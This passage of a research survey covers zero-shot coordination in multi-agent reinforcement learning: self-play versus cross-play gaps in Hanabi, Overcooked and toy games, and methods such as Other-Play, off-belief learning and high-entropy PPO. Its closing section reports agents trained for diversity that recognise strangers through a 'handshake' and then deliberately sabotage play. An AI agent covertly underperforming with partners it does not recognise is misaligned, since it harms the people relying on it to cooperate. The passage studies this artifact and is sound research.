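A shared convention would not fix an agent that leaves the soup on the counter. None of the trained agents scored above 65%, while a hand-designed planning program scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests. These agents had trained with models of human players rather than in self-play, so self-play is not the only kind of training that produces brittle agents.

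Knott and colleagues also tried starting the training games from states taken from games between people. The agents then did better on nearly all kinds of test, but their average reward with 20 unfamiliar partners stayed the same or fell. Agents can therefore get better at handling unusual states without getting a higher average score with unfamiliar partners.

A different approach is to measure how much the new partner resembles the old one. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, had an agent play Hanabi with a new partner and recorded every decision the new partner made. They then checked what the agent's training partner would have done with the same history. The similarity is the proportion of decisions on which the two agree:

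similarity = (1/n) × the number of histories τ, out of n, for which new partner(τ) = training partner(τ)

Ten agents were trained with each of three methods, and all 900 pairings of the 30 agents were tested over 10,000 games each. The correlation between how similar two agents were and how well they scored together was between 0.874 and 0.905, depending on the method. In a straight-line fit, similarity would account for roughly 76% to 82% of the variation in scores.

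The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because 30 of the 900 pairings matched an agent with its own copy, where the similarity is 1 by definition and the score is a self-play score. The correlation also cannot separate the causes of failed coordination, since a partner with a different convention and a partner that merely takes an unfamiliar route would both have low similarity.

How similar two policies appear also depends on the states in which they are compared. *CooT* (2025) compared Overcooked policies on 10,000 random states and found that the training partners differed more from the test partners than a policy that acts at random did (0.33 against 0.30, where 0 means identical). Training with a random policy is unlikely to prepare an agent better for those test partners, so similarity in random states is a poor guide to choosing training partners.

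### Is this overfitting?

Lanctot and colleagues called the problem overfitting and likened training with a mixture of partners to regularisation, a set of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) also uses the term, asking whether agents learn general coordination strategies or overfit to specific training partners.

A supervised model learns from a sample of labelled examples, and researchers test it on other examples from the same source. If it does much better on the training examples, it has picked up accidental features of that sample. In self-play, the training partner corresponds to the training sample, and agents from other runs correspond to the test set. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) tests agents with a separate background population. One of its cooking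 tests penalises overspecialisation by replacing one member of a team of four with an unfamiliar agent. Training with more partners can help, much as training on more examples does. *PopGen* found that agents trained with larger populations did better with the least compatible of their new partners.

In supervised learning, the gap between training and test scores comes largely from estimation error, because the model has seen only a finite sample. With unlimited data from the same source, the two scores would converge. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores, however, can remain even with no estimation error. In the lever game, Hu and colleagues calculated the exact gradient, the direction in which changing the policy would raise the score fastest, instead of estimating it from games. Estimation error therefore cannot explain why their self-play agents failed to coordinate with agents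 from other runs.

Agents trained apart fail to coordinate because self-play optimises a different quantity from the one cross-play measures. If J(π, π′) is the average return when policies π and π′ play together, self-play maximises J(π, π) for policies that learn together, while the cross-play score averages J(π, π′) over policies from different runs. An agent that always chooses action 1 in the three-action game is already optimal for the self-play objective, so more training cannot improve it. Its trouble with unfamiliar partners resembles distribution shift, where a model has to deal with data from a different source than the one it learned from. Changing the objective can help. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies for unknown partners, and policies from different models were largely compatible, though some pairings still showed gaps.

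The term "overfitting" fits some causes of the gap better than others. In the button game, Bob could have learned to read every bulb without scoring any less with his own Alice, so his failure is much like that of a classifier that recognises only the photographs it has seen. In Counter Circuit, too, varied starting states raised both self-play and cross-play scores. In the three-action game, by contrast, an agent has to give up a point with its training partner to score reliably with strangers. In the game with ten identical levers, no policy can beat chance with strangers, so there is no general skill for the agents to learn.

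The test set in cross-play is also less independent than in supervised learning. A classifier's test photographs stay the same when someone changes the classifier, but a new training method changes both the agents and their partners from other runs. If agents from all the runs share a habit, cross-play between them will not expose it. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) found an example in simulations where one agent hands an object to another. The receiving agents had learned to depend on when the giver started to move, and partners from sibling runs had the same timing. Testing with those partners overstated the receivers' robustness by a factor of three, although the study had only two training seeds.

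## How changes in training move the gap

Wolski and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training run. If they are right, a training method that stops agents from forming such conventions should raise the cross-play score a lot and lower the self-play score only slightly. This is roughly what happened in Hanabi, although two of the most effective changes were ordinary training tools that researchers had introduced for other reasons.

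### Other-Play

Self-play training maximises J(π¹, π²), the return of two policies that learn together. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues tested on the lever game, changes the partner:

maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

An agent now has to do well with every relabelled version of its partner. The training program achieves this with a small change to each practice game:

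1. It draws a random symmetry for each agent separately. In Hanabi, this is one of the 120 reorderings of the five colours.
2. It shows each agent the game through that agent's own relabelling, so a red card may look blue to one player and green to the other.
3. It translates each agent's chosen action back into the game's real labels. If the first agent hints "blue", the game carries out a red hint, and the partner sees a green one.
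4. It gives both agents the shared reward and updates the policy as in ordinary self-play.

With the relabelling, the partner can still learn from a hint's literal content which of its cards share a colour and which stack they belong on, but a private rule such as "blue means discard" no longer works because the colour the partner sees changes from one game to the next.

In the three-action game from the previous section, the relabelling turns the partner's action 1 into action 2 half the time, so a pair that always chooses action 1 averages 0 under Other-Play. Action 3 keeps its label and still scores 1, so Other-Play selects it. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play and the actions have no common labels, the other designer can do no better than to use it too. They still need a rule for breaking ties.

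The Hanabi experiments started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game. They compared agents trained with SAD alone, with Other-Play added, with an auxiliary task added, and with both added. In the auxiliary task, the network also predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. Each of the four methods produced 12 agents, from four network designs with three seeds each, and every pairing played 10,000 games.

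| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The four methods' cross-play scores differ by a factor of almost nine, but their self-play scores differ by at most 0.16, so a researcher who looked only at self-play would have concluded that the methods were equally good.

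Other-Play removed 12.84 points of the gap by changing only the labels, which is good evidence that broken colour symmetries caused much of it. But the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetries, removed 15.01 points. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. If so, it discourages arbitrary conventions of every kind, including those that Other-Play cannot prevent, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

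The size of the gap also depends on the mix of networks in each group. Hu and colleagues downloaded an earlier set of self-play agents that differed only in their seeds. The agent with the best cross-play results in that set scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with the others. The group average was probably lower, but 20.99 is still far above 2.52.

### Off-belief learning

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* introduced a method that doesn't need this list, because it controls how agents interpret each other's moves.

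An off-belief agent assumes that all moves so far came from a fixed policy π₀, and that all future moves will come from the policy it is learning, π₁. If π₀ chooses at random, the agent can't infer what a player knows from their choice of hint, so it uses only the hint's literal content. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects sensible play from now on. In the cat/dog game, Bob ignores the light, because a random Alice would be equally likely to switch it on for either animal. Alice therefore gives up 5 points to show him the pet, and agents from separate runs score 5 together, the same as in self-play.

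Formally, Q(a | τ) is the expected return from taking action a after history τ, if the hidden state is what π₀ would have led to and everyone plays π₁ afterwards. The new policy is

π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / [sum of exp(Q(a′ | τ)/T) over all legal actions a′]

where T is a temperature that keeps the choice slightly random. The value of the last move in the game doesn't depend on π₁ at all, the value of the move before it depends only on the last one, and so on back to the start. Each step has exactly one answer, so every training run should in theory arrive at the same π₁.

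This argument holds only if players take turns. If two players move at once, the value of each player's move depends on what the other player is learning to do at the same moment, and the lever problem returns. A designer can put simultaneous moves in an artificial order and hide the first move from the second player, but the resulting policy may depend on the order chosen.

The method can also build conventions back up. Training a level 2 agent uses the level 1 policy as π₀, training a level 3 agent uses the level 2 policy, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts, so it can infer something from the partner's choice of hint. The scores below are for two-player Hanabi, with five runs per method and the same network for all methods.

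| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 2.37 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 0.07 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 0.17 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 0.25 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 0.34 |

Agents without conventions score nearly 21, so conventions are worth about three points in this game. By level 4 the agents have recovered those points and can still play with agents from other runs. This is probably the clearest evidence that conventions only produce a gap when agents choose them arbitrarily in each run. The higher-level agents have many conventions, but they develop them in the same order from the same starting point in every run. The gap still grows a little at each level, possibly because small training errors accumulate, which is what made runs diverge at higher levels in the cat/dog game.

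With three players the advantage over Other-Play is larger. Off-belief agents at level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, against 17.36.

### Why more randomness can produce compatible agents

Forkel and colleagues got even smaller gaps from standard PPO by turning up the entropy coefficient. The entropy of an agent's choice is −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over its actions and p is the probability of each. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Ordinary training changes the policy in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest. With an entropy coefficient α, the direction becomes

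∇J + α × (expected sum, over the steps of the game, of the gradient of the entropy at that step)

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which this direction is zero at only one policy, and training converges to that policy from any starting point. Every symmetry φ of the game leaves this policy π unchanged, so φ(π) = π. Runs with different seeds would therefore reach the same policy, and the gap would be zero.

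When α is very large, the entropy term outweighs the rewards, and the only resting point is the policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The proof shows that as α decreases, this resting point moves smoothly and no second one appears until α falls to some finite value. Uniqueness implies symmetry because relabelling a resting point always gives a resting point, so if there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged.

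The three-action game is small enough to work out by hand, at least for two players who share one policy. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3. At a resting point, the log-probabilities of two actions differ by the difference in their expected scores divided by α. Actions 1 and 2 differ in expected score by 4(p − q), so

ln(p/q) = 4(p − q)/α

Setting p = q always solves this equation. Solutions in which the players favour action 1 or action 2 exist only when α is below about 1.10. In training runs by Forkel and colleagues, agents broke the symmetry at a coefficient of 1.0 but not at 1.2.

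At a coefficient of 1.10, the players choose actions 1 and 2 about 27% of the time each and action 3 about 45% of the time. They average only 0.70 points because they still clash fairly often. But a greedy policy, which always takes the most probable action, now chooses action 3 every time and scores 1. Forkel and colleagues therefore train with high entropy to keep the runs compatible, then make the policies greedy so that the agents stop choosing at random.

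### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers tabular policies, which store a separate number for every action after every possible history. Hanabi has too many histories for that, so a neural network has to share its parameters among them, and the threshold may then depend on the network. The theorem also assumes that training follows the exact direction in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to ordinary steps with noisy estimates of the direction, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof, could not repair it, and published an erratum. They still believe the stronger claim is true.

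Compatibility doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In the cat/dog game, when Alice gives up 3 points to reveal the pet, coefficients between 8.1 and 8.5 produce greedy agents that reveal it and score 7. If she has to give up 8 points, the best compatible policy is still to reveal it, for a score of 2. But at coefficients high enough to prevent symmetry breaking, Bob guesses too randomly during training for Alice to risk 8 points, so she learns to bail out for 1. In Yokai, the gap closed only at coefficients so high that the agents could no longer learn to play properly.

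In a second example from Forkel and colleagues, two players score 3, 3 or 2 points if they both choose the first, second or third action, and nothing if their choices differ. Strangers should choose the third action and score 2. Agents trained with high entropy instead give the first two actions equal probability and the third less. If the tie is exact, their greedy versions pick one of the first two at random and average 1.5 points.

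The direction above assumes that the entropy reward counts only the current step. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, another common form, the agent also earns reward for reaching situations where it can act more randomly later. Suppose the three-action game had an extra round with ten meaningless choices, open only to players who had scored 2 in the first round. Agents rewarded for future randomness would have a reason to coordinate on action 1 or action 2 to reach that round, so a higher entropy coefficient would make them break the symmetry more.

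### One coefficient in Hanabi

For two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues tried ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 and got the best cross-play score at 0.05. They then trained new runs at 0.05, because the best of ten results is probably partly luck. The table shows scores for greedy policies, with four runs per row for two to four players and five runs for five players.

| Players | Coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
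|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 9.06 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 21.19 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.77 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 2.05 |

With four players, the higher coefficient raised the cross-play score from almost nothing to 24.10 and lowered the self-play score by a quarter of a point. The two-player score of 24.45 is slightly above the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues got from their own version of off-belief learning with six levels. Each run also took just over 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for each off-belief run.

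These results support the idea that the gap comes from arbitrary conventions, but they isolate that cause less well than the Other-Play experiment does. An agent whose partner acts more randomly also visits more varied states in training, so high entropy may make policies less brittle as well as more symmetrical. The Hanabi scores do not separate the two effects. In Overcooked, where unfamiliar states cause much of the gap, greedy cross-play scores sometimes kept improving up to an entropy coefficient of 0.50. Forkel and colleagues know of no earlier Overcooked work that used more than 0.1, and some used as little as 0.005.

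The entropy coefficient is not the only setting with this much influence. To judge whether a move was good, PPO combines the rewards that followed it with the predictions of a critic, a part of the program that estimates future rewards. A setting called λ determines the mix, and low values rely more on the critic. Forkel and colleagues varied it in two-player Hanabi, with the entropy coefficient fixed at 0.05:

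| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.80 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.90 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.00 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Their explanation is that a critic can by chance overrate one of two equivalent conventions, and an agent that relies on the critic will adopt that convention. Raising the entropy coefficient can compensate. At λ = 0.80, raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 lifted the cross-play score from 16.18 to 24.32. The agents in the last row also have no gap, but they play badly with everyone.

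In the same set of experiments, four runs with a coefficient of 0.01 and λ at 0.90 scored 22.78 in cross-play, although the main experiment scored 15.45 with what appear to be the same settings. Forkel and colleagues don't explain the difference. Four runs can easily fall into different clusters by luck, but the self-play scores (24.18 and 24.51) also differ by more than expected from their standard errors, so something else about the training may have changed.

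The second row of the four-player results shows that PPO can produce agents that cooperate with strangers when only the coefficient is changed from the first row. A researcher who had tried only the first setting might have concluded that it cannot. The gap therefore depends on a method's settings as well as the method, so "the gap of PPO in Hanabi" is meaningful only when the settings are given. A new method that beats PPO at a coefficient of 0.01 may do so only because that value is a poor choice for PPO. Forkel and colleagues recommend trying a much wider range of coefficients than usual and measuring cross-play at each one, since the problem hardly shows in self-play scores.

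### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play fails when two conventions are interchangeable but the game itself has no symmetry. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Expected Return Symmetries* with another version of the cat/dog game. A correct guess earns 11 points for a dog but 10 for a cat, and turning the light on earns an extra 0.01. No relabelling leaves this game unchanged, so Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play. Yet "on means dog" and "on means cat" earn the same average score, because each animal appears half the time, and agents from different runs still settle on conflicting conventions.

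Muglich and colleagues therefore use a looser definition of symmetry. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, even if it changes the game. Swapping the two meanings of the light is one example. Each agent independently trains several self-play policies, searches for relabellings that preserve their scores, and then uses those relabellings to train a new policy with Other-Play.

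In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues trained six policies for each of five agents, used them to search for relabellings, and kept 11 per agent. They compared these five agents with ordinary agents and with agents given all 120 colour symmetries.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 20.02 |
| PPO + Other-Play, colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 15.20 |
| PPO + Other-Play, learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 2.10 |

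The learned relabellings worked much better than the true symmetries, presumably because they cover conventions unrelated to colour. But the two comparison methods did much worse here than in other experiments. Other-Play with colour symmetries scored 15.32 in the 2020 experiment and 21.77 in the off-belief experiment, compared with 8.61 here, with a different learning algorithm. PPO with more entropy reaches 24.45 without any symmetries, so these results don't establish that agents need learned symmetries in Hanabi.

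The gap also shrank in one kitchen of OvercookedV2, from 155.59 to 12.01, but about 94% of the reduction came from agents getting worse with their own partners. The self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81, while the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8. Muglich and colleagues correctly describe the smaller gap as more consistent coordination, but the agents performed poorly in both self-play and cross-play.

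No relabelling method helps when all the good options are identical. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents coordinate through joint attention instead. In its example, two agents must pick the same card without communicating, but each can observe what the other is paying attention to. They can use this signal to settle on a card during the game, and a stranger can read it as well as a training partner can.

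### Varying the kitchen or the partner

Another approach is to make narrow habits useless during training. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) train an agent only with itself but change the layout for every game. They first used a small grid where two agents must reach different green squares. Agents trained on one fixed layout learn a rule such as "I go up and you go down", which fails when both players have learned to go up. Agents trained on random layouts cannot rely on such a rule, and they scored 0.931 with partners from other runs on a layout none of them had trained on. The highest possible score with a perfect partner was 0.955.

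Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different solvable Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents on these while leaving out the five original ones. The agents averaged 130.51 in cross-play on those five, more than agents that had trained on them with ordinary self-play or with a population of partners. Adding random partner behaviour to the varied kitchens reduced the average to 28.21. They suspect that the two sources of variety together made training too noisy for their network size and training time.

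In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the kitchen fixed and vary the partner. They train a second policy that loses points for coming near randomly chosen states. If some of those states lie on the usual route past the counter, this partner has to find another route. The main agent spends half its training with such partners and half with copies of itself, and it never learns which states its partner is avoiding. The program gradually stops blocking states that are essential to the task, such as the place to pick up a plate, because the agent learns very little from a partner that cannot cook.

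The largest effect came in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990.0 with their own partners and 77.4 with others. Agents trained with blocked states scored 982.0 and 957.2.

Kang and colleagues also compared several methods in Overcooked, with ten runs each. Fictitious co-play, one of the population methods, trains an agent with self-play partners saved at different stages of their learning. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

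| Kitchen | Self-play training | Fictitious co-play | Varied kitchens | Blocked states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |

Blocked states gave the highest cross-play score in all four kitchens. In Counter Circuit, they also raised the self-play score by 88 points, so the agents didn't have to trade one for the other. The gap alone would give a very different ranking there. It is 78 for blocked states, 30 for varied kitchens and −4 for fictitious co-play, whose agents did slightly better with strangers. (Kang and colleagues print the last figure as 4, because they define the gap as an absolute value.)

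Kang and colleagues removed parts of their method in Counter Circuit to check what caused the improvement. Without the partners that avoid blocked states, the cross-play score fell from 168.0 to 38.3, close to the score for ordinary self-play. When the agent trained only with those partners and not with copies of itself, it scored 68.6. The agent therefore needs both the varied partners and practice with a partner who plays normally. The comparison with other methods is less secure, because Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment but used the official implementations of the others.

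The settings also matter a lot in the self-play column. In Forced Coordination, these agents scored 200 with their own partners and 10 with others, a gap of 190. The self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained for the same kitchen did equally well with their own partners, but their gap was only 61.

### Changing the instructions

When a language model writes the policy as a program, researchers can change the goal by changing the prompt. Chirra and colleagues told their models that the final score would come from games with independently written partners, in both seats, and that self-play was only a check on basic competence. The models could not measure cross-play because the partners did not exist yet, so they had to judge which policy would be easiest for an unfamiliar partner to play with. Chirra and colleagues were thus using a prompt to encourage the reasoning that Hu and colleagues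 had hoped to build into a training objective.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* describes a stricter arrangement. Several runs each produce a policy. In each run, a second model, the critic, checks the two players' programs separately against a written rule shared by all runs. The critic also tries to raise the self-play score, but it has no information about the other runs, so only the rule can make their policies compatible. Under the prompt, the rule must be specific enough that independent critics will approve matching policies. However, the more closely the rule is fitted to one game, the more it resembles an agreement made in advance, such as one to pull the third lever.

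## When a small or a large gap misleads

The gap can shrink without agents getting any better at playing with new partners. The easiest way to shrink it is to produce agents that play badly with everyone, because an agent that scores close to zero with its training partner can't score much lower with a new one.

### Agents too weak to have a gap

Hu and colleagues ran into this while looking for alternatives to Other-Play. One alternative they tried was cognitive hierarchies, in which each agent trains with a pool of lower-level agents, the lowest of which moves at random. Lanctot and colleagues had used a similar method in laser tag. Hu and colleagues hoped it would discourage arbitrary conventions in Hanabi, since a random partner's hints have no hidden meaning. The table gives averages for three runs.

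| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.06 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.49 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 5.89 | 2.48 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 7.22 | 2.04 | 5.18 |

The agents at levels 1 and 2 have practically no gap, but they score about 1 point out of 25. Judged by the gap alone, they are as good as the high-entropy PPO agents in the previous section, which had a gap of 0.03 and scored 24.45 in cross-play. The level 5 agents have the largest gap in the table, yet they score about twice as much in cross-play as the level 1 agents. Hanabi scores cannot fall below zero, so the gap cannot exceed the self-play score, and it could not become large until the agents had learned to score more points in self-play.

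A low self-play score doesn't guarantee a small gap, though. Hu and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent trains only with the agent one level below. From level 9 to level 10, the self-play score fell from 10.26 to 6.54 while the gap rose from 3.39 to 4.49. (With three runs per level, these figures are rough.)

High entropy can have a similar effect. In Yokai, the gap closed only once the agents could no longer learn to play properly. Making the policies greedy after training restored the scores in Hanabi and Overcooked but did little in Yokai. Forkel and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might work better. The game itself probably doesn't prevent good cross-play, because GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for it that scored well in both self-play and cross-play.

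Weak play is harder to notice when the agents seem to be playing sensibly. In the cat/dog game where revealing the pet loses 8 points, the high-entropy agents have no gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, but they score 1 by bailing out when partners who had never trained together could score 2.

A short calculation shows why training misses the better score. Alice can earn 1 by bailing out, so giving up 8 points is worthwhile only if Bob's turn earns more than 9 on average. With an entropy coefficient of α, Bob learns to choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(score/α). A correct guess scores 10, bailing out scores 1 and a wrong guess scores −10, so his turn earns more than 9 on average only if α is below about 4.05. At that value, he guesses correctly 90% of the time and nearly always bails out otherwise. Forkel and colleagues found that agents stop breaking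 the symmetry only at coefficients where Alice already prefers to bail out.

### Tasks that need little coordination

Skilled agents can also have no gap because the task requires little coordination, as in the apple-gathering game, where independent learners lost only 0.3% of their score with agents they hadn't trained with. It is harder to tell whether this explains why *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* found almost no gap between five training seeds.

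The researchers first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, then adapted it through self-play on another city's map. During self-play, an agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A penalty kept it close to the imitation policy. The researchers tested all 25 pairings of the five seeds at 48 checkpoints (policies saved during training), spread over three pairs of cities. Self-play and cross-play success rates never differed by more than half a percentage point. At the last checkpoint for the move from Boston to Singapore, both were 93.9%.

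This is good evidence that these agents don't depend on habits peculiar to one training run, but much weaker evidence that self-play in traffic produces no conventions.

First, success in these tests seems to depend mostly on following the road. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal within nine seconds. After adaptation to Singapore, 7.7% of drives failed, but only 0.7% failed with a collision, and most of the rest ran out of time. Even before adaptation, when 57.7% of drives failed, failures that involved leaving the road were about nine times as common as those that involved a collision. Clashing conventions could still have caused new collisions in cross-play, but evidently did not. The study's realism score, which accounts for collisions and near misses, was also almost the same in both settings.

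Second, all five runs start from an imitation policy that already contains human driving habits, so in effect they share the same conventions before self-play begins. The penalty then keeps them near that policy. The researchers credit this setup for their agents' compatibility. They also trained agents from scratch without human data, and these reached a success rate of about 99%. Cross-play between those agents would have better tested whether self-play alone creates incompatible driving habits, but the researchers ran cross-play only between agents that started from the imitation policy.

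Another test in the same study suggests that the runs may share a habit. The adapted agents succeeded less often when all the other cars followed recorded human routes. The researchers attribute this to the agents having learned to merge and yield as if others would respond. If so, agents from every run probably learned this, and pairing them with each other could not reveal it. However, recorded cars don't respond to anyone, so even an excellent driver might do worse in this test.

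A gap can also be small because conflicting conventions rarely come up. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four Hanabi agents, pairing agents at random within each population. Agents scored about 23.5 within their own population and about 20 with the other, a fairly modest drop. But the agents' tabulated responses showed that the two populations used colour hints very differently and that both broke the colour symmetry. The agents still did well together because they seldom gave colour hints. Cross-play scores weight each convention by how often the tested agents use it, so a partner who often gave colour hints could have had far more trouble.

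### High cross-play scores from shared code

Agents trained in separate runs of one program share its code, which can make them compatible with each other in a way that would not help them with agents from anyone else's program. Treutlein and colleagues make this argument using a game in which Other-Play fails. Two players each pull one of two levers, see which lever the other pulled, and then pull again. In each round they gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't.

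Other-Play relabels the levers separately for each player, so in the first round the players can match only by luck, and the round is worth 0 on average. The labels then stay the same for the rest of the game. If the players match in the first round, they can use that lever as a reference point in the second, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, nothing distinguishes one player from the other, so they can only choose at random again.

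When both players follow the same rule, the second round is worth 1 point half the time and averages 0 otherwise, so the whole game is worth 0.5. Treutlein and colleagues proved that both rules maximise the Other-Play objective. But a player who repeats and a player who switches fail in the second round whenever they succeed in the first, so they average −0.5. In a large population split equally between the two rules, the self-play score is 0.5 and the cross-play score is 0.

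This tie exists only because there are two levers. With ten levers, "switch" leaves nine to choose from, and repeating is the only good rule. But such ties may be common in larger games. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties could explain why the Hanabi agents trained with Other-Play alone still had a gap of 8.61. If so, better optimisation could not remove the gap.

Treutlein and colleagues' solution is a tie-breaking rule that all the runs share. Each run trains several policies and keeps the one the rule ranks highest. They proved that this is the best possible method for players who share no labels, and that if one player uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too.

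The rule can be almost anything. In their experiments, it was an untrained neural network with random weights generated from a fixed seed. The network assigned a number to each possible course of the game, and a policy's rank was the average of these numbers over the games it produced. They trained 320 policies, divided them into ten groups of 32, and used this ranking to choose one from each group. When paired with one another, the ten chosen policies scored close to the theoretical maximum.

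The gap closed because all ten groups used the same random network to choose among policies they had already learned. With another seed, the network might have favoured switching in every group. The shared seed is in effect an arbitrary convention, so two laboratories that used different seeds could still end up with incompatible agents, even though each would find almost no gap among its own runs.

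Relabelling the game at test time exposes simpler forms of this problem. Suppose a program for the ten-lever game always chooses the first lever on its list. Its runs will score 1 with each other, but if the tester shuffles the list separately for each run, cross-play will fall to 0.1. Treutlein and colleagues relabelled their test games this way, but their tie-breaking method still scored well because they had designed the network's ranking not to depend on labels. A researcher can therefore shuffle every label and still miss an arbitrary agreement in the code.

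Some tie-breaking rules are easier to defend. Repeating a choice that has just worked is simpler than switching, and strangers might well think of it independently. But in some games any tie-breaking rule is arbitrary. In another example, Treutlein and colleagues add a final round with a task for the first player only. The task is unrelated to the earlier rounds, but it makes the two players distinguishable. Other-Play then learns policies in which, after a mismatch, one particular player always moves to the other's lever. Such a pair averages 2 points, while a pair that chooses at random after a mismatch averages 1.5. Which player should move is still arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues think choosing at random would be more reasonable. Since the best solution to the formal problem requires the arbitrary choice, they conclude that the formal problem describes zero-shot coordination poorly.

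Their remedy lets designers share high-level ideas but no implementation details, which would rule out the common random network. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so the condition has no formal definition yet.

### Agents that sabotage strangers

Large gaps can also be misleading. A low cross-play score usually suggests that agents have learned different conventions, but the agents may instead have learned to recognise unfamiliar partners and play badly with them on purpose.

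Ordinary self-play doesn't reward agents for scoring badly in cross-play, but some methods do, in order to create varied practice partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) explains the reasoning. Two Overcooked agents may take different routes around the kitchen and still work together perfectly, so different movements are weak evidence of different strategies. If the agents score badly together, their strategies seem more likely to be incompatible. The training program therefore adds policies one at a time, rewarding each new policy for a high self-play score and penalizing it for scoring well with its most compatible earlier policy.

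An agent trained for high self-play and low cross-play scores can meet this objective without learning a new strategy. Sarkar and colleagues give an example in which one cook begins with a "handshake", putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same run picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. A partner from another run leaves it there, and the first cook does nothing useful for the rest of the game. The handshake barely lowers the self-play score but makes the cross-play score very low, even if both runs cook the same way. Sarkar and colleagues also mention Hanabi agents that deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game.

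Their remedy, mixed-play, makes sabotaging a partner risky. The program starts some training games with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches to pure self-play without warning. An agent that finds the plate untouched can no longer be sure it is playing with a stranger, so it may lose reward if it stops cooperating.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, and both must move at every step. They score well if they land on the same space, but if either steps off the line, the game ends with a large penalty. After training one ordinary self-play agent, they trained a second agent to be incompatible with it, trying different weights on mixed-play.

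| Weight on mixed-play | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play games with a step off the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 2.008 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 1.712 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 1.800 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 1.272 | 0% |

The agent that sometimes steps off the line has the largest gap. The agent trained with a weight of 0.5 has a slightly smaller gap but is a better example of a different convention, since it plays perfectly with its own partner and never ends the game on purpose. It also scored higher with two partners that Sarkar and colleagues wrote by hand, one that tends to go left (1.384 against 1.128) and one that tends to go right (0.128 against −0.656). A weight of 1 was too high, because in 24% of cross-play games the resulting agent played perfectly with the agent it was supposed to differ from.

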